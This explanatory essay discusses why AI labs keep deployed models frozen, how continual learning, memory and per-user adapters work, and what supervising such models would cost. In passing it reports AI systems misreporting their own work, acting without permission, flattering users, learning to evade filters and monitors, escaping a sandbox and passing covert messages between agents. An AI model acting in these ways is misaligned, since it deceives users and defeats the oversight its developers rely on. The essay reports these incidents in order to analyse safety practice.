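# Why AI labs keep deployed models fixed, and how models that learn from each user could be supervised

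## How a model is released, and how it could go on learning afterwards

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. A model acquires its abilities before release, in a long and expensive process, and normally stops learning afterwards. Every user gets the same model, and the company improves it by replacing it with a newer one. If a programmer corrects an assistant's mistake, the assistant may therefore make the same mistake the next day.

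Some researchers and a growing number of startups want models to keep learning after release. Researchers call this continual learning, meaning a lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour that comes from its own experience in use. It could make assistants more useful, but people would then be using a system slightly different from the one the company tested. How much that matters depends on what changes inside the system and how many people the change affects.

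### Weights, training and adapters

A language model contains billions of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns the text it receives into an answer. Training is the process that sets them. A training program gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the fragment that actually follows, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It then moves every weight a little in the better direction:

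new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training use other material, such as people's ratings of answers, to make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Inference uses the model's weights without changing them, so a conversation by itself adds nothing to the model that a later conversation could use. The weights change only if someone trains the model again.

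Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's past contracts. It can change all the weights, or engineers can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small added set called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a large table of weights W, LoRA trains two much thinner tables, B and A, and adds their product to W, so the model calculates with W + BA. Together, B and A contain only a small fraction as many numbers as W, and removing them restores the original model.

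### The release cycle

A deployed model is frozen if its weights do not change through use. Freezing is one step in a cycle. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes that cycle using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot.

Developers first train CodeBot on code written up to some cut-off date. They then freeze it, which means they stop training and choose one checkpoint as the candidate for release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes the tests that currently follow. Testers use benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), long conversations, tasks in which the model acts with tools, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. They also examine related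 copies of the model, such as one without its safety training. If the results satisfy the company, it deploys CodeBot, and users work with the same weights for months. Eventually the developers collect feedback, train CodeBot v2 and put it through the tests too.

Because of this order, users get the same model that the testers examined, and the findings hold until the next release.

Companies also use conversations with users to train later models. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns off a setting. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise and education workspaces. Woodward (2026), the executive responsible for the Gemini app, writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Google trains on users' prompts and Gemini's responses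 after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. What one person types can therefore affect a model's weights, but only in a later version released to everyone, after the company has selected the data and tested the result.

A model with frozen weights can still give different answers from one week to the next. It normally picks each fragment of text at random from a range of likely ones, so freezing the weights fixes only the probability of each answer. The model is also only one part of what the user interacts with. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish it from the AI system, which combines one or more models with an interface and a configuration. The provider can change that configuration at any time. If it rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own words, a chatty assistant may become terse. If it tightens a filter on questions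 or answers, a request that used to go through may be refused. Providers can also change the routing, which sends some questions to a small, cheap model and others to a larger one.

The provider may also swap in a new version under the same product name. New versions can follow quickly. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #192* that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative complains that companies reveal little about how often they update their models. A user who notices that an assistant has changed therefore has little reason to conclude that it learned from use.

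### Levels of learning after release

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into levels according to which part of the system changes with experience. The levels can be told apart by what changes in a recipe assistant when a user says "I'm vegetarian".

In a frozen system, nothing carries over from one query to the next. If a user says she is vegetarian and then asks for a dinner recipe in a separate query, the system may well suggest one with chicken. A frozen system is more limited than a frozen model, because a model with fixed weights can be part of a system that stores a great deal of information between queries.

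The first level of learning takes place within a session. The model reads the conversation so far along with each new question, so if a user says they don't eat meat, a recipe it gives ten minutes later leaves meat out. A new chat doesn't include the earlier conversation, so the model no longer has that information.

At the second level, the system writes to a store outside the model and reads it back in later sessions. For example, it might save a note that a user is vegetarian, then put that note before her request for a meal plan the next week. The model's weights don't change. Pacchiardi and colleagues also place several other techniques at this level, including instruction files that an agent (a system that acts through tools) can reuse, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages.

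At the third level, learning changes the model's weights or, in some research systems, the agent's architecture. The recipe assistant would treat every accepted or rejected suggestion as a training example, and after some months it would favour meatless dishes although no note recorded why. The weights of the continually learning CodeBot likewise change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so by month six it differs from both the month-one version and the version the evaluators saw.

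A system can combine the levels. The probability of an answer depends on the query x and on a state z that past use can shape. In a frozen system, z never changes.

Writers disagree about how much of this counts as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights and says that ChatGPT is only looking something up when it recalls a user's name. The Gradient Flow newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses a working definition that also covers memory and revised instructions, provided that the improvement lasts and the system checks it for damage elsewhere. Pacchiardi and colleagues count even learning within a session, but they exclude fine-tuning that a user orders once and new versions from the provider, because neither is continuous and autonomous. Requiring a change to last puts the line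 between the first level and the second. That seems the right place for questions of supervision, because if a change disappears when the chat ends, the next session starts with the system that the company released.

### Learning from everybody or from one user

Developers also have to choose whether a model learns from all its users together or from each one separately. If the recipe assistant changes its weights, its developer could pool every user's reactions to update one shared model. If some users then took to lentils, everyone's suggestions would change. Or the developer could keep a variant for each user, a copy whose weights have changed only through that person's use, perhaps as an adapter on top of shared weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that stored memory allows the same choice, while learning within a session naturally concerns one user. A variant shared by all of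 an organisation's staff falls in between.

If all customers share one model, the provider has only that model to test, however often it changes. Giving each person or firm a separate variant means more models to test, but a bad lesson taught to one variant doesn't spread to the others.

### What the products do now

The memory features of the three large assistants all belong in the same place on this grid: stored memory, separate for each user.

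OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory was developed in stages. In April 2024 the company introduced saved memories, a list of notes that the model wrote during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as telling it to remember something. In April 2025 it added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and compiles memories without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. The notes are now updated as time passes, so a trip to Singapore planned for July is recorded as a past trip once July is over. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on the user's written instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

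Memory can change an assistant's behaviour a lot. In an OpenAI demonstration, the assistant answers a question about flash equipment for underwater photography with a generic shopping list when memory is off. With memory on, it names a part that fits the user's camera and housing. Companies choose demonstrations that flatter their products, but this one shows how much an assistant can adapt to a person just through the text it reads.

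Anthropic keeps what Claude remembers as short files sorted by topic, which the user can open, edit or delete. Claude adds to them during a chat, so if a deadline changes in one conversation, Claude has the new date in the next, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The feature is on by default for individual accounts and off for organisations until an administrator enables it. By default Claude saves nothing on subjects such as health, religion or politics. Each project has its own memory, and paying users can have Claude search their old chats using retrieval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

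Gemini builds a profile of the user from past chats. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google first offered this feature to paying subscribers and in February 2026 began extending it to free users everywhere except Europe. A separate feature, Personal Intelligence, looks things up in the user's Gmail, Photos and other Google services. Woodward describes asking Gemini for his licence plate number in a tyre shop, which it found in a photograph. He adds that Google does not train directly on the photographs or emails; the system refers to them when it replies. In November 2026 Google began to let users read and rewrite the profile itself. This was officially limited to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account abroad.

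None of the three companies' product documentation describes a general assistant whose weights change as a person uses it. That omission is weak evidence about what the companies do internally, but outside accounts are consistent with it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable ones. Gradient Flow describes memory and revised instructions as already arriving, and regular weight updates as the harder step.

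Some companies sell narrower forms of learning that change a model's weights. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose core business is some version of learning from use. One of them, Trajectory, lets customers connect an openly available model to their own applications and retrain it automatically on data about its performance there. Inc. Russia lists Harvey and Rogo among Trajectory's clients and says they use the service to train models in contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory's founders insist that people keep control of the training, which puts the service near the border between continual learning and frequent fine-tuning. The closest example for a model shared among users is the code editor Cursor, which frequently releases updates trained on its users' reactions.

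| What changes | For one user | For one organisation | For everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Agents whose instructions a firm revises from its own records of use | Possible in principle; the three assistants keep memory separate by user |
| Weights | No general product from the three large labs | Open models that firms retrain through Trajectory | Cursor's coding model; also ordinary new versions, if one counts them as learning from use |

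Research on models that alter their own weights is at an early stage. In November 2026 a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities published a preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, with its training tools switched off. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the model received graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. Under the same procedure, only three of eight reported sessions ended in a submitted edit, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains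 did not accumulate, and the model learned from marked exercises, which are much cleaner than users' chat messages.

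## Why labs keep control over what their models say

When everyone uses the same fixed weights, the company that trained them can largely decide how its assistant answers. Labs rarely explain why they keep the weights fixed, so outsiders infer the reasons from contracts, safety policies and what the companies do when something goes wrong. Some of those reasons support keeping the model on the company's servers, or letting customers decide when it changes, but not freezing it.

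### How a lab shapes a model's answers

Training has the deepest effect, because its later rounds teach a model to follow instructions, keep to a certain tone and refuse certain requests. Written rules guide this training. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it describes as a public framework for how its models behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. A published rule takes effect only through training or through text that the model reads before it answers.

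The system prompt is text of that second kind. A lab can rewrite it without retraining the model, and the online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes such edits as a widespread way to fix failures that appear after release. But the system prompt still depends on training. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize trusted instructions over other text, and a model without that training might let a user's message override the company's.

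Other controls work from outside the model. Filters block some questions and answers. The company can limit or close the account of a person who keeps trying to get instructions for a weapon, for example. It also chooses which version of the model people get. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A company can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

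These means would not all suffer equally if a user's interactions could change the weights.

| Means of control | Effect of letting use change the weights |
|---|---|
| Training | Later learning can override it |
| Published rules | The text stays the same, but the model may follow it less closely |
| System prompt | The company can still rewrite it, but the model may give it less priority |
| Filters | They keep working, unless the model learns what gets past them |
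| Account enforcement | It stops the person, but a shared model keeps what that person taught it |
| Version choice | The company can restore an old checkpoint and lose whatever the model has learned since |

Filters hold up well because a fixed filter doesn't change along with the model. But the filter's verdicts can still influence the model's training. If a user marks an answer as bad whenever the filter blocks it, and the model learns from those marks, it gradually learns wordings that the filter lets through. Similarly, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a model learning from the scores of a monitor, a program that watches it for harmful behaviour, is in effect training to get past that monitor.

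How much a company can fix by closing a user's account depends on whether users share the model. Someone might spend a month teaching a shared model bad habits before the company notices. Closing the account would stop further teaching, but the model would keep the bad habits. If that person had a separate variant, the company could delete it with the account.

### Commercial reasons

Reputation is the oldest commercial reason for caution. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and told people that it would get smarter as they talked to it. Within a day users had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated what a user typed, so Tay is poor evidence about the effects of changing weights. But the posts still embarrassed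 Microsoft, even though users had supplied the words.

Tay also posted in public. A variant that learns from one person would mostly embarrass its maker in private, until somebody shared a screenshot.

Business customers also need a model to behave next month as it does today. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims and has checked it against 5,000 old ones. If the model changes, the insurer no longer knows its error rate. Providers therefore let programmers "pin" a version by requesting a dated release by name. For example, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to the GPT-4o release of 6 August 2024, whereas plain gpt-4o can point to a newer one. The insurer's 5,000 checks then remain a fair guide to the error rate until the provider retires that version, although a pinned model's output still varies somewhat at random.

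Learning from use needn't take this away. The insurer could pin a checkpoint of its own variant, run a later checkpoint on the same 5,000 claims, and switch once it was satisfied with the results. Business customers have reason to resist changes they didn't choose, but the insurer would be choosing this one.

Promises about data put a firmer limit on shared learning. OpenAI, for example, promises not to train on data from business, enterprise and education workspaces by default. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, so a law firm's draft contract could turn up in an answer to the opposing side. OpenAI would break its promise if a shared model learned from every conversation. It could leave those customers out, but then the model would learn nothing from the people who use it for the most specialised work. Training a separate variant for each firm would avoid leaks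 between customers, but it would still require the firm's consent because it uses the firm's data for training, even if only the firm benefits.

Labs' legal exposure is growing. In late September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. In the motion, which thezvi quotes, the attorney general argues in part that OpenAI admits to selling a service without fully understanding how it works. Thezvi reports that some commentators doubted the case on free-speech grounds. Other claims concern a single conversation. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* links to a report of a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking seizure medication.

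A frozen model makes a dispute of this kind easier to investigate. If the company has kept the conversation, the system prompt and any memory the model read, its engineers can run the same version on the same text many times and count how often the advice comes up. With a model that learns from use, they would also need a copy of the weights from that day. Frozen weights help establish what happened, but they don't settle who is liable, and providers' statutory duties are a separate matter.

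Central control also lets a company respond to a legal complaint everywhere at once. According to thezvi, Claude received an update in the autumn of 2026 that steers it away from exactly recreating other people's video games. Anthropic may have been worried about copyright claims, though that is a guess. If every user had a variant of Claude with different habits, the company couldn't assume that one such update would work on every variant.

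The last commercial reason is protection against copying. A rival can send a model many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones, a practice called distillation. This can give the rival's model some of the skills that the first company paid to develop, even though the rival never sees the weights. According to thezvi, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the new favourite target of fraudulent distillation. Companies forbid the practice in their terms of use and can close accounts that send suspiciously many questions.

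Freezing a model's weights does little to prevent distillation. It may even make distillation easier, because answers collected in March and in June come from the same model. Concern about copying is a reason to keep the weights on the company's own servers. EA Crux Project's *Structured access* quotes a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane, who argued that cloud services give developers more scope to control use and prevent unauthorised changes than software running on users' own machines. A company could also host a personal variant on its servers, at some extra cost. A company worried about copying has much more reason to stop customers from downloading their variants than to refuse to offer variants at all.

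### The model that testers examined

The main argument for releasing only the model that testers examined is that a safety test is evidence about one set of weights in one set of conditions. If the company releases those weights, the evidence still applies, except where real use differs from the test. If the weights have changed since the test, someone must also show that the change did no harm.

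Safety policies at the labs rest on a similar idea. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Any such rule requires reviewers to decide whether a model has passed a threshold, which is hard when the model may be more capable next week. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of leading companies, found that they typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies therefore allow for retesting, but testing a released model every few months is very different from testing one that changes daily.

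OpenAI's rules for complying with European and Californian law are more relevant to models that learn from each user. According to Blockport's summary, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its safety report on a model if further training changes what the model can do. Read literally, that could require a new report each time a user's variant acquired a significant skill, though OpenAI presumably had new model versions in mind.

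Releasing the same model that was tested does not guarantee safety. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods, which OpenAI had given to a limited number of its own staff. The model misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

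So a company can test a model, change nothing and still be surprised by what it does. This weakens the claim that fixed weights make a model predictable, but they still make failures easier to investigate. When a frozen model fails, engineers can reproduce the failure, turn it into a test and run that test on the next version. If the weights keep changing, engineers must first find out whether the fault was there at release or came from something the model learned afterwards.

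Realistic tests would narrow the gap between test and use. Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, told Insurance Journal (*AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026) that testers must get as close as possible to the threat they want to measure. He and others have suggested giving some models controlled internet access. Irregular has an interest in this debate, and its own configuration errors had let models reach the internet during some tests. Realistic tests would be even harder to build for a model that learns from each user, because testers would have to reproduce months of one user's habits, corrections and files as well as the setting.

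### Why safety training comes last

Labs normally train a model how to behave in the final stage of training. That stage can correct habits from earlier stages, and no later training can undo its effects. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety measures and argues that they lose it when a model keeps learning after deployment.

The rule for adjusting weights shows why. Added up over a month of small updates with a constant step size, it gives:

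weights after a month of use = weights at release − step size × (sum of the changes in error per unit change in the weights, measured on that month's material)

The lab's behaviour training shaped the weights at release, but it isn't part of the objective that later updates optimise. If users reward an assistant for finishing their work, the updates train it to finish their work. Where this conflicts with honesty, the new training data doesn't favour honesty unless the provider adds material that does. How far the model moves depends on the size and number of the updates, and on how well the earlier training resists change.

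Human jobs suggest what pressures a model that learns from its users could face. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* observes that people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and that people who sell things often become better at manipulating others. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The task itself rewarded concealment, without any user having to set out to corrupt the model.

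Users could also deliberately misuse a model that learns from them. Some labs remove dangerous material, such as text on biological weapons, from a model's training data, but a model that learns in use could acquire the missing knowledge from its users. Filtering what it learns would only partly prevent this. When a customer pays for fine-tuning today, the provider can inspect the whole set of examples before training begins. Someone teaching a deployed model could supply the examples one at a time over weeks, and each could look harmless by itself.

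A provider could partly restore the order of training by giving the model a short course of behaviour training every night before putting it back into service, so that safety training again comes last. The essay adapts this procedure from work by Jackson and colleagues (2026). Learning in use could even help, because a company that saw a model misbehave in a new situation could retrain it quickly instead of adding another line to the system prompt. The essay expresses doubt that methods that teach new skills well will teach good behaviour equally well, and as far as the labs have disclosed, nobody has yet tried the nightly course on a large public assistant.

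### Training without the internet, and safety cases

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced two decisions about training in the laboratory rather than learning in use. Both followed an incident in July, when agents the company was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The decisions are relevant here because they set out the conditions under which OpenAI thinks it is safe to change a powerful model's weights.

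On 23 October OpenAI said that it would train its frontier models without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models still use browsers and programming tools, but inside an "offline world" of saved web pages, and that agents can communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't specified those safeguards. Anthropic had started to limit its newest models' access two weeks earlier, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

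The isolation had already failed once, on 20 September, when a model used an error in the network settings to get out of the offline environment. OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October and, during the pause, had teams of its own models attack the barriers. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that the attackers found no easy route to the internet that they could have hidden from its monitors. They did find unknown software flaws and ways out of the virtual machines, the simulated computers that confine each agent. They also passed messages between agents that should have had no contact, by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

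OpenAI's reasoning is more relevant to deployed models than the engineering is. *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) turns this into a general policy. While a model is in training and its behaviour is uncertain, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As more people get access to the model, first employees and then the public, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

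The other decision was a proposal that OpenAI published on 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives scores. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, which are used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls the standard an aspiration and concedes that AI will have trouble meeting it, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

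*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the proposed guidelines. Several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time, the run would pause automatically. If a model turned out to misbehave, developers could trace every later use of it, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they could remove its influence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would check the training data automatically and by hand, and would store records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

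thezvi thinks the full list would be a large improvement on current practice, but he doubts that it would add up to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines also cover reinforcement learning only. OpenAI explicitly left out deployment, both inside the company and outside it.

### What the same rules would require of a model that learns in use

OpenAI has not said how either measure would apply to such a model, so what follows is inference. Its staged policy assumes that a model changes first and has contact with the outside world afterwards. A model that learns in use is still changing, which by OpenAI's reasoning calls for isolation, but it needs contact with users because it learns from them.

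Whether OpenAI's October decision allows a model to learn from its users depends on when the weights change. A provider could keep an assistant's weights fixed all day and train it overnight on the day's conversations. The training needs no internet connection, so the provider could do it in isolation, test the result and release it in the morning. This is the ordinary release cycle on a much shorter schedule, and nothing in the decision rules it out. But an agent that sends real emails, runs real programs and adjusts its weights after each success or failure can't do this offline. To allow it, OpenAI would have to make an exception to its rule or argue that the rule doesn't cover a released model making small changes. The second argument has some force, because the company adopted the rule for powerful models that had not finished their safety training, and a slightly adjusted assistant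 poses less danger than an unfinished frontier model.

Safety cases are hard to apply to personal variants because there would be too many updates to review. If a provider had a million variants, each updated once a day, three senior reviewers who each spent one minute on every update would need a total of 50,000 hours a day. They could realistically review only the procedure: what kinds of data may change a variant, how large a change may be, which automatic tests it must pass and what stops it. The safety case would then depend on whether the limits they approved in advance hold for variants that no person has examined.

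Tracing would also have to start earlier, with users' conversations. A developer who discovers in the lab that a model misbehaves has to find the data and models it influenced. A provider of assistants that learn from users would need to know which conversations produced each update, and whether any later model learned from the updated assistant's answers.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects labs to respond to such difficulties by keeping the systems that learn most freely in-house, perhaps giving a few trusted research partners access, and releasing tested snapshots of these systems. It calls a general release of systems with unlimited and unreadable learning "somewhat unlikely". Competition could change that if openly available models learned without limits and became clearly more capable as a result.

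### Who gains from central control

Labs have good reasons to control their models, and they also profit from doing so. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* links to a report, headlined as a question of safety or market control, on accusations that the large labs are slowing AI progress. That dispute is about the pace of development, but the same suspicion easily applies to frozen models. When users correct a shared assistant, the company may use the corrections to improve the next version, which it sells to everybody, while those users get nothing they can take to a competitor.

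However, market position is not a very convincing explanation for why models stay frozen. It better explains why labs host them centrally. An assistant that had spent two years learning a customer's work would be much harder to leave than one that treats everybody alike. A company that cared only about keeping customers would therefore want its models to learn, as long as it kept the result on its own servers.

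The objection about power is harder to answer. A few companies write the rules for assistants that a great many people use, and a change to those rules reaches all of them at once. The update that steered Claude away from copying video games is a minor example. thezvi, who thought the restriction obviously right, reports that many people objected. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that the company save its anxiety for biological weapons. Whether or not the restriction was right, Anthropic made the decision and users learned of it afterwards. Companies could use the same power to change how an assistant discusses an election or a medical treatment.

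OpenAI replies that commercial competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company adds that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. It cites its training pause as a safety decision that weakened its position against competitors. It also publishes its Model Spec, so outsiders can compare what a model does with what the company intended.

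Competition lets a user who dislikes one assistant's manner switch to another, but this helps less if every large lab has the same legal worries and settles on the same restrictions. Publishing the rules makes a company easier to criticise, but doesn't give its critics a formal say in the rules.

Letting models learn from their users would not automatically give users this power. The company would still choose what counts as a good answer, how far a variant may depart from the shared model, and which lessons the system discards. Users would gain real control only if they could make some of these choices or run the model themselves. Firms that retrain openly available models already have much of this control, but they also take on most of the work of checking what their models have learned.

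## What it costs to serve a different model to each user

Assistants are affordable partly because many people use the same weights at the same moment. A provider would lose that saving if it gave every user a full copy of the model, but would keep most of it if each user had only a small adapter on top of shared weights.

### Why sharing weights saves money

A language model generates its answer one fragment, or token, at a time. For each token, the processor must read the model's weights from memory and calculate with them. It calculates much faster than it can fetch data, so memory speed typically limits how fast the model generates text, as *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) explains. Providers therefore use batching, in which the processor reads the weights once to compute the next token in many users' answers.

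Suppose a model has 70 GB of weights and runs on an Nvidia H100, a GPU (the type of processor that runs most large models) that can read at most 3.35 TB a second. One reading takes:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.021 seconds

If 64 people share the model, each gets a token after those 21 milliseconds. If each has their own full copy, the GPU must read 64 copies to produce the same 64 tokens, which takes about 1.3 seconds. The provider could avoid the delay by giving each person a separate GPU, but it would then need 64 GPUs to serve the same people that one GPU could serve with a shared model.

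This example leaves out the KV cache, a record of the conversation so far that the model also reads for every token. Each conversation has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce this reading. The online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, needs about 160 KB of cache per token of conversation. Sixty-four conversations of 8,000 tokens would fill about 86 GB, more than the model's weights take up and more than an H100 can hold. Providers therefore spread a model and its users' conversations over several GPUs.

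The 21 milliseconds is also a minimum. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 serving one user reached only 27% of its peak memory speed, though with much smaller models.

A larger batch lowers the cost per token until calculation takes as long as reading the model's weights from memory. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that this happens at about 240 simultaneous users for an ordinary model with two-byte weights. The number is higher for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks called experts and send each token through only a few. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a lecture by the head of the chip startup MatX, gives 2,000 to 3,000 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pope says that serving users one by one can cost a thousand times as much as serving them in large batches.

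At rental prices, a private copy of a model costs more per token than a shared model. Fireworks AI, which hosts openly available models, charges $8.00 an hour for an H100. At 21 milliseconds a token, one user with a private 70 GB copy would get at most 172,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of at least $46 per million. For models that its customers share, the company's standard rates are $0.20 to $15.00 per million output tokens.

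### The size of an adapter

The size of a LoRA adapter depends on its two thin tables, B and A. If the full table W is square with width d, it contains d² weights. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, so together they contain 2dr. The number r is the adapter's rank, which the developer chooses. With d = 8,192 and r = 16:

- full table: 8,192² ≈ 67.1 million weights
- adapter: 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights, or 0.39% as many

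If a model has 80 layers and the developer adapts four such tables in each, the adapter has 320 × 262,144 ≈ 83.9 million weights. At two bytes a weight, it takes up about 168 MB per user, or 168 TB for a million users. A million full copies of the 70 GB model would take up 70,000 TB.

The example's dimensions roughly match those of Llama 3 70B, but two of the four adapted tables in each layer of that model are narrower than the example assumes. With their true sizes, the adapter is 131 MB. If the developer also adapted the three large tables that make up the rest of each layer, the adapter would be about 414 MB. Size is proportional to rank, so at rank 64 all these figures would be four times as large.

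Adapters are much bigger for mixture-of-experts models, because each expert needs its own pair of thin tables. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at rank 64, an adapter takes 1.05 GB for Llama 3 70B and 6.18 GB for Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer. The Qwen model is 60 GB, so ten users' adapters would take up about as much memory as the model. A developer could adapt only the tables outside the experts, but most of the model's weights would then stay the same for every user.

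### Running many adapters on one model

A provider can merge an adapter into the model by calculating W + BA once and storing the result. This adds no work when a single variant is running, but it produces a full copy for every user. The alternative is to keep the two parts separate:

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x stands for the numbers that represent one user's current token inside the model. The processor reads W once to calculate the time-consuming part, Wx, for the whole batch, then adds each user's small correction. In the example with 64 users, it also has to read about 10.7 GB of adapters, which adds about 3 milliseconds to the original 21.

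Two systems of this kind, Punica and S-LoRA, were developed by separate groups in 2023. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the adapters in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper than a GPU's. While one batch is running, the system uses the queue to predict which adapters the next batch will need and copies them to the GPU. Adapters and KV caches share one pool of GPU memory, divided into small pages so that adapters of different sizes don't leave unusable gaps.

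Sheng and colleagues tested S-LoRA on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, with a model of 7 billion weights. S-LoRA completed 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. With five merged copies of the model, the rate was 2.04 requests a second, and 100 copies didn't fit in memory. The number of stored adapters barely affected S-LoRA's speed because the GPU works only with those in the current batch.

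In that test, popular adapters received more of the requests, as one would expect when many customers use the same legal or medical variant. With personal variants, nearly every request in a batch would need a different adapter. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this slows vLLM, a widely used serving program whose adapter code derives from Punica. With the batch held at 256 requests, raising the number of adapters from 8 to 128 increased the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a model with 3 billion weights, and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for one with 7 billion.

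Much of this delay was avoidable. The software reserved enough GPU work for each adapter to serve the whole batch, even when only two people were using that adapter. Matching the reserved work to actual use raised throughput (requests completed per second) by factors of 2.33 and 2.44 on the two models, without skipping any of the adapters' calculations.

Li and colleagues raised the gain to as much as 3.02 by dropping the adapter partway through an answer and letting the shared model finish. Accuracy fell by 2.89% on average compared with using the adapter throughout, and they offer no guarantee for any particular request. This shortcut seems a poor fit for personal variants. If a user had taught an assistant to end its reports with a list of open questions, the shared model might leave the list out.

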